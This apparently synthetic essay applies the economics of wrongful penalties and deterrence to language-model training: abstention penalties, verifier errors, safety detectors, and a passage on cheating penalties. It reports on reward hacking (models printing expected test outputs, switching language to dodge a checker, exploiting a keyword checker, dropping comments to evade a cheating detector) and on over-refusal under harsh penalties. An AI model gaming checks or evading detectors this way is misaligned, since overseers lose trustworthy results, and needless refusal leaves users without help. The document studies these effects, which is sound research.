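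The economic models also treat people's abilities as fixed, while an AI model is supposed to improve during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics problems, starting from about 70 percent accuracy. With a penalty that required 75 percent confidence, the model's accuracy passed 75 percent within 40 steps and it kept answering. With a penalty that required 90 percent, accuracy on the problems it still answered reached only 77 to 80 percent before answers disappeared from the samples, and it ended up abstaining even on problems it had solved in all eight earlier attempts. This is a reason for milder penalties, at least early in training, even if no penalty is wrongful.

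Che and colleagues would remove the exit option from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, a scoring rule rewards accurate reports, and the developer applies the threshold only when the model goes into use. Wrongful marks would then do much less damage. If the verifier rejected 5 percent of right answers at random, an always-right model would learn to report 95 percent confidence, and the developer could lower the threshold to allow for it. A systematic error in the verifier would still distort the reported confidence on the questions it affected, but the model would keep giving answers that someone could check.

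Finally, a verifier's ε and m depend on the outputs it sees, and training changes those outputs. The works' inspector, by contrast, had the same margin of error however much agent the works used. Some changes are harmless, such as a model learning to write its answers in the format the verifier accepts, but training also favours bad answers that the verifier misses. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models and only 17 percent from strong ones. If it also rejected more than 17 percent of the strong models' right answers, its J would be negative and training would make those models worse.

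That verifier rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent of those to the hardest quarter. By the abstention formula, a model that is always right should answer the easy problems until λ reaches about 166 but stop answering the hard ones once λ passes 1.04. These figures come from fixed sets of outputs, and few studies have measured how a verifier's errors change while a model trains against it.

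## Laboratory experiments with people

Training moves an AI model towards whatever scores best, but the economic formulas hold for people only if people weigh penalties the way the theory assumes. Crime statistics are a poor test of that assumption because they don't show which convictions were wrongful, and a rise in convictions could come from more crime, more wrongful penalties or fewer missed violations. In a laboratory, researchers can set the error rates themselves and see who breaks the rule.

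### A game of theft

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports the most direct test. Students in Milan started with some money, usually €10, and decided whether to steal €10 from another student. The instructions used the word "steal". Every student made this choice, and a random draw afterwards decided whose choice counted. The software then checked everyone. It fined a thief €10 but let him keep the stolen money, so if the check made no errors, he ended up with the amount he had started with.

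In the first study, 48 students each made ten decisions. When the check made no errors, 29 percent stole, although they gained nothing by it. When it missed half of the thieves, 81 percent stole. When it caught every thief but also fined half of the honest students, 87 percent stole. When it missed a quarter of the thieves and fined a quarter of the honest students, 77 percent stole. In all three cases with errors, the check's discriminating power, J, was 0.5, and theft paid €5 more than honesty on average.

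Wrongful penalties therefore weakened deterrence even when no thief escaped, as Png had predicted. The experiment gives less evidence about how closely deterrence follows J. Because the fine only equalled the loot, any error made theft profitable, and Rizzolli and Stanca tried only two values of J, 1 and 0.5.

The second study compared the two errors more carefully, with 144 new students who each made a single decision. When the check missed half of the thieves, 27 of 36 students stole, compared with 33 of 36 when it fined half of the honest students. The difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

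### Why wrongful penalties might do more damage

Under the standard formula, the two errors weaken deterrence equally. Rizzolli and Stanca gave three reasons to expect wrongful penalties to weaken it more, starting with risk aversion, which in their model means that each extra euro matters less the more a person has. With either error, theft leaves a student €10 better off half the time and no worse off otherwise. That gain takes him from €10 to €20 when the check misses thieves, and from nothing to €10 when it fines honest students. If the first €10 matters more to him than the second, he has a stronger reason to steal when the check fines honest students.

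Another reason is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys a gain of the same size. A wrongful fine reduces the student's starting money, while an undetected theft adds to it. People may also object to unjust punishment in itself. Punishing someone who obeyed the law contradicts the law's rules on how to behave, whereas failing to catch a thief does not.

To separate risk aversion from the other two explanations, Rizzolli and Stanca varied how much money students started with. A student who starts with nothing and faces a check that misses thieves can end up with the same sums (€0 or €10) as one who starts with €10 and faces wrongful fines. A student who starts with €20 and faces wrongful fines can instead end up with €10 or €20. The table shows the share of students who stole in the second study.

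| Possible final sums | Check misses half of thieves | Check fines half of honest students |
|---|---|---|
| €0 or €10 | 94% | 92% |
| €10 or €20 | 75% | 78% |

The type of error made almost no difference once the sums were the same. Students stole more when they might otherwise leave with nothing, whichever error created that risk. Rizzolli and Stanca conclude that risk aversion explains the whole gap, and find no sign of loss aversion or a special dislike of unjust punishment. With only 36 students in each group, however, the data can't rule out a difference of about 12 percentage points in either direction. Their earlier working paper, Rizzolli and Stanca (2009), had given the dislike of unjust punishment a small role.

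The effect of risk aversion is surprisingly large for a stake of €10. *In Dubio Pro Reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) repeats a well-known argument that it should be small. Suppose someone always refuses a coin toss that would lose him $10 or win him $11, and his only reason is that extra money matters less the more he has. To be consistent, he would also have to refuse a toss that would lose him $100 or win him any sum, however large. Ordinary risk aversion should therefore matter only when the stakes are large compared with a person's lifetime income. The Milan students probably judged the €10 separately from the rest of their money. They received no attendance fee, so a student who finished with nothing went unpaid for his time.

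Nicita and Rizzolli list several reasons why wrongful convictions could weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals. They keep loss aversion and, for crimes that pay in money, risk aversion. They add that people give small probabilities too much weight. On the curve they use, a 1 percent risk of wrongful conviction weighs about as much as a 9 percent risk would for someone who took probabilities at face value. The theft game can't test this idea because its error rates, 25 and 50 percent, were too high.

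An offender feels guilt whether or not a court convicts him. A convicted person feels shame whether or not he broke the law, so shame works like an addition to the fine. Neither emotion makes wrongful convictions more or less harmful to deterrence than wrongful acquittals. Only indignation, which a person feels when he is convicted despite obeying the law, makes wrongful convictions more harmful. The model describes how indignation would affect crime if people felt it strongly enough, but the Milan results give little reason to think they do when €10 is at stake.

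### Punishing on unreliable information

A computer imposed the fines in the theft game, but in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), students in Bonn decided whom to punish. Each student in a group of four received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens but the contributor only 0.4. Students then saw what the others had apparently contributed and could spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from the target.

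These reports were right every time in some groups, 90 percent of the time in others, and only 50 percent of the time in a third set. A wrong report showed a random number. Doubt made students punish more often, although Grechenig and colleagues had expected it to make them more reluctant. Students with perfect information used 13 percent of their opportunities to punish, compared with 25 percent when half of the reports were wrong. With these less reliable reports, students punished a little less severely each time, but the total amount of punishment was still almost two-thirds higher.

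Contributions averaged 16.8 tokens with perfect information, 16.4 when 90 percent of the reports were right and 11.3 when half were. Groups that could not punish averaged about 9. Punishment based on bad information may have encouraged some cooperation, although the difference could be due to chance. When half of the reports were wrong, the fund earned each student about 6.8 tokens a round, but punishment destroyed about 5.5. Students who had equally bad information but could not punish earned about four tokens more per round than those who could.

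In the groups with 90 percent accuracy, students contributed almost as much as with perfect information, so errors had hardly weakened deterrence, but they continued to spend heavily on punishment. In the last five rounds, these groups achieved 44 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 69 percent for groups with perfect information. The difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance.

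Punishment also affected later behaviour. When a student had contributed less than the group average, each punishment point he received was associated with a rise of about 0.7 tokens in his next contribution. When he had contributed the average or more, each point was associated with a fall of about 0.5 tokens. The dilution formula doesn't include this effect because it assumes that people respond to the penalties they expect, not to those they have already received.

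### Harsher penalties with the same errors

Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, varied both the severity of punishment and the rate of error. In Sydney, 339 students played 50 rounds in groups of three. Each round, a student either kept 20 tokens or put them all into a fund that paid each group member half a token for every token contributed. In half of the groups, the public record wrongly listed contributors as non-contributors 10 percent of the time, but always listed non-contributors correctly.

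Some groups could not punish. Under regular punishment, each token spent took three from the target, but no more than the target had earned from the game that round. Under strong punishment, each token took six, with no limit on the loss.

| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
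| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

Average earnings rose with the severity of punishment when records were accurate, but were lowest under regular punishment when records contained errors. The advantage of strong over regular punishment is fairly clear. The evidence that regular punishment is worse than none is weaker, because a regression supports that conclusion but a direct comparison of group averages does not.

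Regular punishment was expensive and deterred little. A student who kept his tokens gained 10 that round, and if the record listed him as a non-contributor, the others took at most about 7 from him on average. Under strong punishment, they took about 10. Strong punishment also raised contributions enough that students spent less than half as much on punishment. This fits the earlier argument for raising a penalty to offset dilution, but the harsher penalty only brought earnings back to roughly what groups earned without punishment.

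Punishing contributors made them less likely to contribute in the next round. The effect was much smaller when the public record wrongly listed them as non-contributors. They may have resented punishment less when they could see the mistake that caused it, which would fit Nicita and Rizzolli's account of indignation.

When students choose the punishments, they also partly determine how many wrongful penalties there are. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, avoided this by having a computer impose the fines in an experiment with 390 economics students in Copenhagen. In groups of five, each student gained 0.7 points for every point kept out of the common fund. The fine was 60 or 80 percent of the points kept, so only the larger fine made contributing worthwhile for a selfish player. When the computer made no errors, the 80 percent fine raised contributions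 from 24 to 86 percent of the students' points.

The computer then made errors of one kind or the other, at a rate of 25 or 50 percent. In a wrongful penalty, it fined a student as if he had contributed nothing, and in a missed violation, it fined him nothing. By the dilution formula, an 80 percent fine with a 25 percent error rate should deter only as well as a 60 percent fine without errors, which is too small to deter a selfish player. Contributions did fall, by more when errors were more frequent and by more under the larger fine. They also fell under the 60 percent fine, which should not have deterred a selfish player even without errors. Both kinds of error reduced contributions equally, a result that Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) repeat in the journal version.

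Groups could then state how much they would pay to face one kind of error instead of the other. Someone who always contributes loses an average of 8 points a round from a 50 percent risk of a wrongful 80 percent fine, but loses nothing directly from missed violations. Students would pay to avoid wrongful penalties, but no more than they could expect to save. They did see wrongful fines as less fair, though. In a questionnaire, 58 percent called a wrongful fine unfair or very unfair, compared with 45 percent for a missed violation.

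### When the enforcer is a person

Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues (2015) argue in *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* that when guilt is uncertain, higher fines can make enforcers less willing to punish, which weakens deterrence. Their laboratory results fit this theory. In an earlier version of the study, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel report that punishment was less likely when both fines and uncertainty were high, and that participants acting as judges cared far more about wrongful penalties than about missed violations. Andreoni expected the same response from juries.

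Other experiments produced conflicting results. In *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, Baumann and Friehe found that the quality of the evidence affected how often uninvolved participants punished, but the size of the sanction did not. Potential offenders responded strongly to the chance of punishment but not to its severity, which suggests that raising fines would do little to offset dilution. But Markussen and his colleagues describe an experiment by DeAngelo and Charness in which rare, severe penalties deterred speeding better than frequent, mild ones with the same expected cost.

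Students in Bonn punished more when they knew less, while the judges in the study by Feess and colleagues held back. This may be because the Bonn students had a stake in the outcome: they were punishing people whose free-riding cost them money. *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (2016) compares central punishment with punishment by fellow group members and finds that only punishment by fellow members often targeted people who had cooperated. At intermediate levels of error, punishment by fellow members also escalated and badly reduced efficiency. Voting may also help. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (2019), Ambrus and Greiner found more cooperation and higher earnings when a majority had to approve each punishment than when individuals punished on their own, with and without errors.

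### No way to leave

These experiments measure dilution and the cost of punishment, but they provide almost no evidence about chilling, because honest students in Milan could not avoid the check and contributors in Copenhagen could not avoid the risk of a wrongful fine. To measure chilling, the theft game would need an exit option, such as taking €7 and skipping the check. An honest student who faces a 50 percent risk of a wrongful fine would finish with €5 on average, so he would do better to take the €7. If the only errors were missed thefts, he would keep his €10 and have no reason to leave.

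The closest experiment is in *Information-sensitive Leviathans* (Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni, 2016), where players could move between groups with different systems of punishment. How often players chose central punishment depended on how well they could observe one another's contributions and on whether cooperative players escaped punishment. This suggests that people try to avoid wrongful penalties when they can. But the groups all carried out the same activity, so the experiment doesn't show how many players would have given it up.

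The stakes were also small. Students in the theft game earned about €11 or €12 on average, while a real conviction can end someone's career. Nicita and Rizzolli expect risk aversion to matter more when the stakes are that high, and use this to explain why criminal courts require stronger proof than civil ones. Real punishment may carry a moral message that a fine lacks. Rizzolli and Tremewan (2018) designed a later stealing experiment to compare fines with non-monetary punishments of equal value, because people may treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

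Nearly all the participants were students, and researchers told them the exact error rates, which were often far higher than those of a breath test. Outside the laboratory, people have to guess how often errors occur. Rizzolli and Stanca cite an argument by the economist Isaac Ehrlich that wrongful convictions could strengthen deterrence if the public mistakes them for correct ones, because offenders would then seem more likely to be caught. This effect can't occur in an experiment where researchers announce the error rates.

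## Training experiments with language models

The students in the theft game had no way to avoid the check. Researchers can give a language model that option by letting it reply "I don't know", and then vary the penalty for wrong answers while keeping everything else the same. Mohamadi and colleagues did this in a method called Reinforced Hesitation, in which a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ.

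### Harsher penalties with nearly accurate marking

The experiments trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with a separate run for each penalty. Each trained model then attempted each of 2,538 other problems 16 times.

| Penalty (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
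| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and lost less than one right answer per hundred attempts. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 was a much worse trade, because the model gave up about 7.6 right answers for each wrong answer it avoided. That is still worthwhile for someone who thinks a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if the harm is only five times as great. A severe penalty can therefore make a model too cautious for its users even if the marking is accurate.

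However, the λ = 10 model was not obviously too cautious for its penalty. On the 878 problems where it abstained at least half the time, the model trained without a penalty succeeded in 75 percent of its attempts, well below the 91 percent confidence that the abstention formula requires for answering.

The checker also wrongly rejected some answers that differed from the official one only in notation, about 1.3 percent of the right answers from the model trained without a penalty. By the formula, this raises the confidence needed to answer at λ = 10 only from 91 to 92 percent, so these errors can't explain much of the caution.

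On logic puzzles, training did produce more caution than the penalty justified. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. When trained with a penalty of λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle and so scored an average of 0. The model trained at λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 under the same penalty, so a much better policy was possible.

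The λ = 10 run nearly had the same outcome. About a quarter of the way through training, the model was abstaining on 97 percent of the easy puzzles, but this fell to about 10 percent by the end. Some needless caution remained. The model trained without a penalty solved one puzzle on every attempt. The λ = 10 model abstained on 72 percent of its attempts at the same puzzle, and made no errors on the remaining attempts. This is the spillover from hard questions to easy ones that Che and colleagues described.

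The scoring may have contributed, because an answer that the software couldn't read, or that ran past the length limit, lost one and a half times as much as a wrong answer. Before training, the model ran past the limit on about 90 percent of the hard puzzles, so a higher λ also made long attempts riskier. In 59 percent of a sample of 44 abstentions, the stated reason was time or effort, with phrases like "this is taking too long".

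The effect of a given penalty also depends on how much the model knows. Qwen3-1.7B gets about half of a set of medical exam questions right, and at λ = 10 it abstained on 99.6 percent of them. That was close to what the formula recommends, since even the λ = 5 model, which answered only 7 percent of the questions, was right on just 87 percent of those.

A developer can recover some lost answers by starting with the most cautious model and passing the questions it declines to models trained with milder penalties. On MATH, a chain running from λ = 10 down to λ = 1 got 88.5 percent right and 6.9 percent wrong, using about one and a half queries per problem. But the λ = 1 model alone did almost as well with a single query, so the chain adds little for a developer who would accept the milder penalty.

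Another approach, close to the one Che and colleagues recommend, is to train a model to report its confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained this way with Damani and colleagues' method. The results were similar at low penalties. At λ = 10, the confidence-reporting model abstained on 55 percent of attempts and answered 43 percent correctly, while the model trained with the penalty abstained on 34 percent and answered 63 percent correctly. Their error rates were nearly equal. The confidence reports were informative, but the model reported confidence below the 91 percent cut-off for many of its right answers.

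### Penalties written in the prompt

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and stating the penalty in the prompt would be much easier. But in tests by Mohamadi and colleagues, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 hardly reacted to such warnings. None of them abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, even with a stated penalty of 100, although they got between 6 and 36 percent wrong. Some models did react on harder, graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, raised its abstention rate from 5 to 21 percent, but that was still too little, since a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99 percent confidence.

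Training a single model with varied penalties helped it adjust to them only slightly. The model trained on MATH problems whose penalties differed and were stated in the prompt, and its abstention rate changed by 8 percentage points between the mildest penalty and the harshest, compared with a range of 34 points across the separately trained models.

GPT-4o responded much more strongly when *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) told it to answer multiple-choice questions only if its confidence was above a stated level. It abstained more as that level rose. If anything, it was too cautious. When its measured confidence was 80 percent and the required level was only 46 percent, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. These instructions may have been easier to follow because they stated the threshold directly, so the model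 didn't have to work it out from a penalty.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. The instructions that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made the model abstain most often when the required confidence was 100 percent.

More recently, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the effect of wording separately from that of severity, using four families of small open models, each at three stages of training. With a stated threshold of 75 percent, the models abstained on 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models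 could have answered many of those questions correctly, since they got between 35 and 61 percent right when they had to answer.

Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they did not have to judge their own confidence, and asked whether to give that answer. The threshold still had little effect on their decisions. A high rate of abstention is therefore weak evidence that the penalty affected a model's decisions, because merely mentioning the option to abstain can produce it. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that in a case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75 and 90 percent they all scored worse than a model that never answered.

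### Wrongful marks when the model has to answer

Most experiments on marking errors use the opposite design, in which the model must always answer and the error rate varies. Gupta and Joshi survey these results. Rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14 percent of right ones, and 42 to 65 percent on general science questions. Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5 percent were right. Most of these had failed because of their language, format or notation.

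The software's settings greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Xin tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on answers mathematically identical to the official ones. One configuration accepted 95 percent of them and another only 54 percent.

Marking errors during training often lower a model's final accuracy only slightly. Xu and colleagues trained one model with an ordinary checker and another with a small language model that re-examined rejected answers. Average final accuracy was 51.8 percent with the ordinary checker and 54.5 percent with the re-examination, which added about 6 percent to the time for each training step. Lv and colleagues found that reversing the marks on 40 percent of questions lowered a model's final score on 500 MATH problems only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. The theory predicts a small loss like this when errors are random and the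 model can't abstain.

The tolerance has limits. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30 percent of the marks. In a study by Cai and colleagues, accuracy reached only 20.4 percent with a checker that rejected answers because of their format, compared with 31.2 percent after a correction for the error rate.

Models can also learn to avoid wrongful penalties that follow a pattern. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected answers in English, the model began answering in Chinese. This avoided the checker's mistakes without improving the answers.

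Wrongly accepting answers is usually more harmful than wrongly rejecting them. Rad and colleagues compared the two errors on programming tasks, keeping the checker's discriminating power the same (J = 0.3). The final score was 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections, and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. The gap is much larger when a model can discover which wrong answers the checker accepts. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell from 86 percent to less than 1 percent.

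The reassuring results warrant caution. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the MATH score of one such model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. If a model improves with random rewards, its improvement with a faulty checker is weak evidence of how much the checker's errors matter.

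### Penalties for suspected cheating

Developers also use penalties to stop models from exploiting their tests. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write programs that pass a set of visible tests. The model could solve the problem honestly or cheat, for example by printing the expected outputs. A program that passed earned a reward of 1, and the researchers subtracted λ times a suspicion score between 0 and 1. They compared a detector that reads the model's internal states as it writes with one that reads them after the model is asked whether it responded truthfully.

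The table shows results on new problems over the first 120 training steps. Some training problems had visible tests that required a wrong output.

| Penalty (λ) | Cheating share of passes, first detector | Cheating share of passes, truthfulness question | Honest passes per attempt, first detector | Honest passes per attempt, truthfulness question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 82% | 8% | 8% |
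| 0.5 | 81% | 53% | 10% | 17% |
| 1 | 30% | 39% | 23% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | 4% | 27% | 29% |

Harsher penalties more than tripled the rate of honest passes. In all the paper's experiments with λ at 2 or 10, the first detector's penalty raised that rate to between 27 and 32 percent. The change comes at around λ = 1 because a successful cheat that the detector fully recognises earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure that raises no suspicion earns 0. If λ is below 1, getting caught cheating still earns more than failing honestly.

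Severe penalties did not eliminate honest work here, but the model had to submit a program every time, so it could not avoid the detector. If the detector gives every honest program a suspicion score of 0.05, then at λ = 10 an honest pass earns 0.5 and an honest failure loses 0.5. Passing is still worth 1 more than failing, so the wrongful penalties do not affect the choice between them. They would matter if honest programs that passed received higher suspicion scores than honest programs that failed. At λ = 10, an average difference of 0.1 would cancel the whole reward for passing. If the model could also have declined the task for a reward of 0, even uniform suspicion would have mattered, because an honest attempt would have a positive expected reward only if it had a better than even chance of passing.

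Honest attempts could still be incorrect. With the penalty, only 16 to 17 percent of attempts were honest and also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 percent without it. The original cheating rate was high partly because the instructions told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", so a model with ordinary instructions would have less room to improve.

A severe penalty worked badly with a weak detector. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector that looked only at the words in the program, the model learned to evade it. By step 240, cheating had risen back to 46 percent of passing programs in training, and the detector gave low scores to 339 of 344 cheating programs. Most of these programs no longer contained comments, which had apparently revealed the cheating before.

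### Severity and wrongful flags together

Safety training is the most obvious case in which a model can be wrongly flagged and can also refuse to answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to be helpful while a detector scores the harmfulness of its answers. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the harmfulness score exceeds a limit, much like the graduated fine at the dye works.

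Pandit and colleagues compared a penalty λ that varied between 3 and 10 during training with one fixed at 30. With the adjustable penalty, many answers to prompts designed to defeat the safety training still scored as unsafe. With the fixed penalty, every answer scored as safe, but many scored low on helpfulness. They conclude that the high penalty suppressed safe and potentially useful answers.

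This fits the theory of chilling, but the measurement is much weaker than the one on MATH. The comparison changed both the size of the penalty and how training set it. The safety scores came from the same kind of detector the model had learned to satisfy, and the results are plots of scores with no count of refusals.

A second experiment is more informative because people judged the answers. It combined two detectors with two training methods. The older detector came from Safe-RLHF, by Dai and colleagues. It was trained partly on pairs of answers, and had to score one as more harmful even when both were harmless. On a set of 1,000 labelled answers, it caught all 534 unsafe ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, for a J of 0.09. The new detector was trained on answers labelled simply safe or unsafe. A version trained on the same data as the older one flagged 22 safe answers and missed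 8 unsafe ones, for a J of 0.94.

| Detector | Penalty weight | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe but unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Adjusted during training | 64.0% | 59.2% | 4.8% |
| Older | Fixed | 70.3% | 63.0% | 7.3% |
| New | Adjusted during training | 75.3% | 65.6% | 9.7% |
| New | Fixed | 93.6% | 90.3% | 3.3% |

The better detector made the trained models both safer and more helpful, particularly with the fixed penalty. It is less clear whether wrongful flags caused over-refusal. Safe but unhelpful answers, the closest available measure of over-refusal, became less common with the better detector under the fixed penalty but more common under the adjustable one.

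The older detector may also have kept models from avoiding the penalty by refusing. In one of Pandit and colleagues' examples, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the answer is a refusal that describes social engineering as dangerous and unethical. The detector scored this refusal 0.70 and marked it unsafe. If a refusal is as likely to be penalized as a helpful answer, a model gains nothing by refusing. A detector can therefore wrongly flag many answers without teaching a model to refuse, as long as it flags refusals too.

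A cleaner test would vary the penalty and the rate of wrongful marks separately, with abstention always available and never penalised. Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty with few wrongful marks, and Yue and Vance varied the wrongful marks with λ fixed at 1. The abstention formula predicts that the effect of wrongful marks depends heavily on the penalty. Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers on a sample of MATH problems. If those errors were random, they would matter little at λ = 1. At λ = 10, even a model that was always right would score higher by abstaining, although Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 model still answered about two-thirds of the time. Four training runs would be enough for a first test, with λ at 1 and at 10 and the checker's wrongful rejections either repaired or left in place.

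## Field evidence from courts, medicine and online platforms

Field researchers can see a surgeon give up an operation or a website delete a page, but they usually can't tell whether the feared penalty would have been deserved. Schwartz complained in 1998 that there was no evidence on which errors courts make or how those errors change behaviour. More evidence exists now, but most of it concerns fear of penalties in general rather than of undeserved ones.

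The two fears are hard to separate. Suppose delivering high-risk babies is worth $30,000 a year to an obstetrician, but malpractice claims over those deliveries cost her $40,000, so she stops. Of that, $25,000 might pay for injuries she caused by carelessness and $15,000 for injuries nobody could have prevented. In that case, wrongful liability drove her out, because accurate courts would have charged her only $25,000 and she would have continued. Society lost work worth more than the harm it did. If the amounts were $35,000 and $5,000, she would rightly have stopped even if courts were accurate.

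Suppose the legislature halves all damages. Her costs fall to $20,000, and she returns to work in both cases. Counting obstetricians before and after the reform would show the same increase whether the reform did good or harm.

### Doctors who turn patients away

Kaplow cites two 2005 studies in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as suggestive evidence of chilling. Pew Charitable Trusts, which financed the project that supported both studies, summarises them in *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005).

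David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania physicians in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery and obstetrics. About nine in ten said they practised defensive medicine, ordering or avoiding care mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. Since 2000, 42 percent had restricted their practices because of liability concerns. Some had dropped procedures prone to complications, and others avoided patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue. Some radiologists had stopped reading mammograms. Newswise's *Defensive Medicine Widespread Among Physicians in Specialties at High Risk of Lawsuits* calls these restrictions "avoidance behavior", which is the exit option in the economic models.

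Some physicians took too much care. When researchers asked emergency physicians, orthopaedic surgeons and neurosurgeons about their most recent defensive act, more than half described ordering a scan or X-ray that they didn't think the patient needed.

These are doctors' own accounts of their motives, from a time when insurance was expensive and many doctors wanted malpractice reform. The percentages were far higher than in previous studies, and the researchers attributed the difference to conditions in Pennsylvania. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these doctors would have cut back anyway.

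Avoiding patients who seem litigious comes closest to showing a fear of wrongful claims, because a patient's temperament doesn't change the quality of the surgery. But a litigious patient is also more likely to sue over a real mistake. And if insurance premiums depend mostly on specialty and location, a careful surgeon pays about as much as a careless one and may leave because of the premium even if every verdict in the state is correct.

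The other study, by Daniel Kessler, William Sage and David Becker, measured behaviour directly. They used national records of where physicians practised from 1985 to 2001 to compare states that adopted malpractice reforms, particularly limits on damages, with states that didn't. The number of physicians grew 3.3 percent more in the reform states, about the increase they would expect from an 11 percent rise in earnings. Most of the difference came from older doctors putting off retirement and new doctors starting to practise, rather than from doctors moving between states, which would not have raised the national total.

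States choose whether to reform, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways. In Texas, the number of physicians per head grew more slowly in the four years after a later reform than it had before, probably for reasons unrelated to malpractice law.

Even if the 3.3 percent figure is right, limits on damages reduce both deserved and undeserved awards, as in the obstetrician's case. Pew notes that neither study measured patients' unmet medical needs or the benefits they might get from the malpractice system. The extra physicians may have been valuable, but the studies don't show that they were.

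### Patients who cannot sue

NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) points out that similar patients rarely differ in whether they can sue. The US military was an exception because active-duty members treated at military hospitals could not sue for negligent care, while their dependants at the same hospitals could. Anyone the military health system sent to a civilian hospital could also sue.

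*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) combined these rules with the closure of military base hospitals. When a base hospital closes, active-duty patients and dependants both have to go elsewhere, but only the active-duty patients gain a right to sue. Suppose, in an invented example, that spending after a closure rises by 10 percent for dependants, because civilian hospitals cost more, and by 15 percent for active-duty patients. The extra 5 percentage points would then reflect the right to sue.

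"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" reports "suggestive" evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduces spending on hospital stays by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients.

Immunity removes the fear of both deserved and undeserved lawsuits, so the study design alone doesn't isolate the effect of wrongful penalties. The health results help separate the two. If fear of deserved lawsuits had made doctors more careful in useful ways, patients who couldn't sue should have done worse. If the extra care really was useless, fear of deserved lawsuits can't easily explain it, because an accurate court would not hold a doctor liable for omitting a useless scan. Doctors would order one for legal reasons only if they expected courts to make mistakes or demand too much.

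This study is the strongest evidence from medicine that fear of wrongful penalties changes behaviour, but it depends on the finding that patients suffered no measurable harm. Active-duty patients are mostly young and fit, so an omitted test might rarely hurt them. Military doctors also treated dependants who could sue, and may have used the same habits with all their patients, in which case the 5 percent estimate is too low. The study concerns excessive care and doesn't show whether any doctor gave up a type of work.

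According to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Medical Malpractice and the Feres Doctrine*, the Defense Secretary may now pay malpractice claims by service members, so military doctors' work is no longer entirely exempt from claims.

Excessive care makes sense for a doctor only if it lowers the risk of a claim. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* reports that physicians who spend more on their patients face fewer malpractice claims. This fits the model of the dye works, but we would also see it if the extra spending prevented injuries, in which case at least some of that spending would not be waste.

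### Payments that insurers refuse

Insurers penalise doctors much more often than courts do, but much more mildly, by refusing to pay for treatment already given. In *A Denial a Day Keeps the Doctor Away*, Dunn, Gottlieb and colleagues examined the billing records of about 81 million American visits from 2013 to 2015. The table compares Medicaid (the public programme for people with low incomes), Medicare (which covers the elderly) and commercial insurance.

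| | Medicaid | Medicare | Commercial |
|---|---|---|---|
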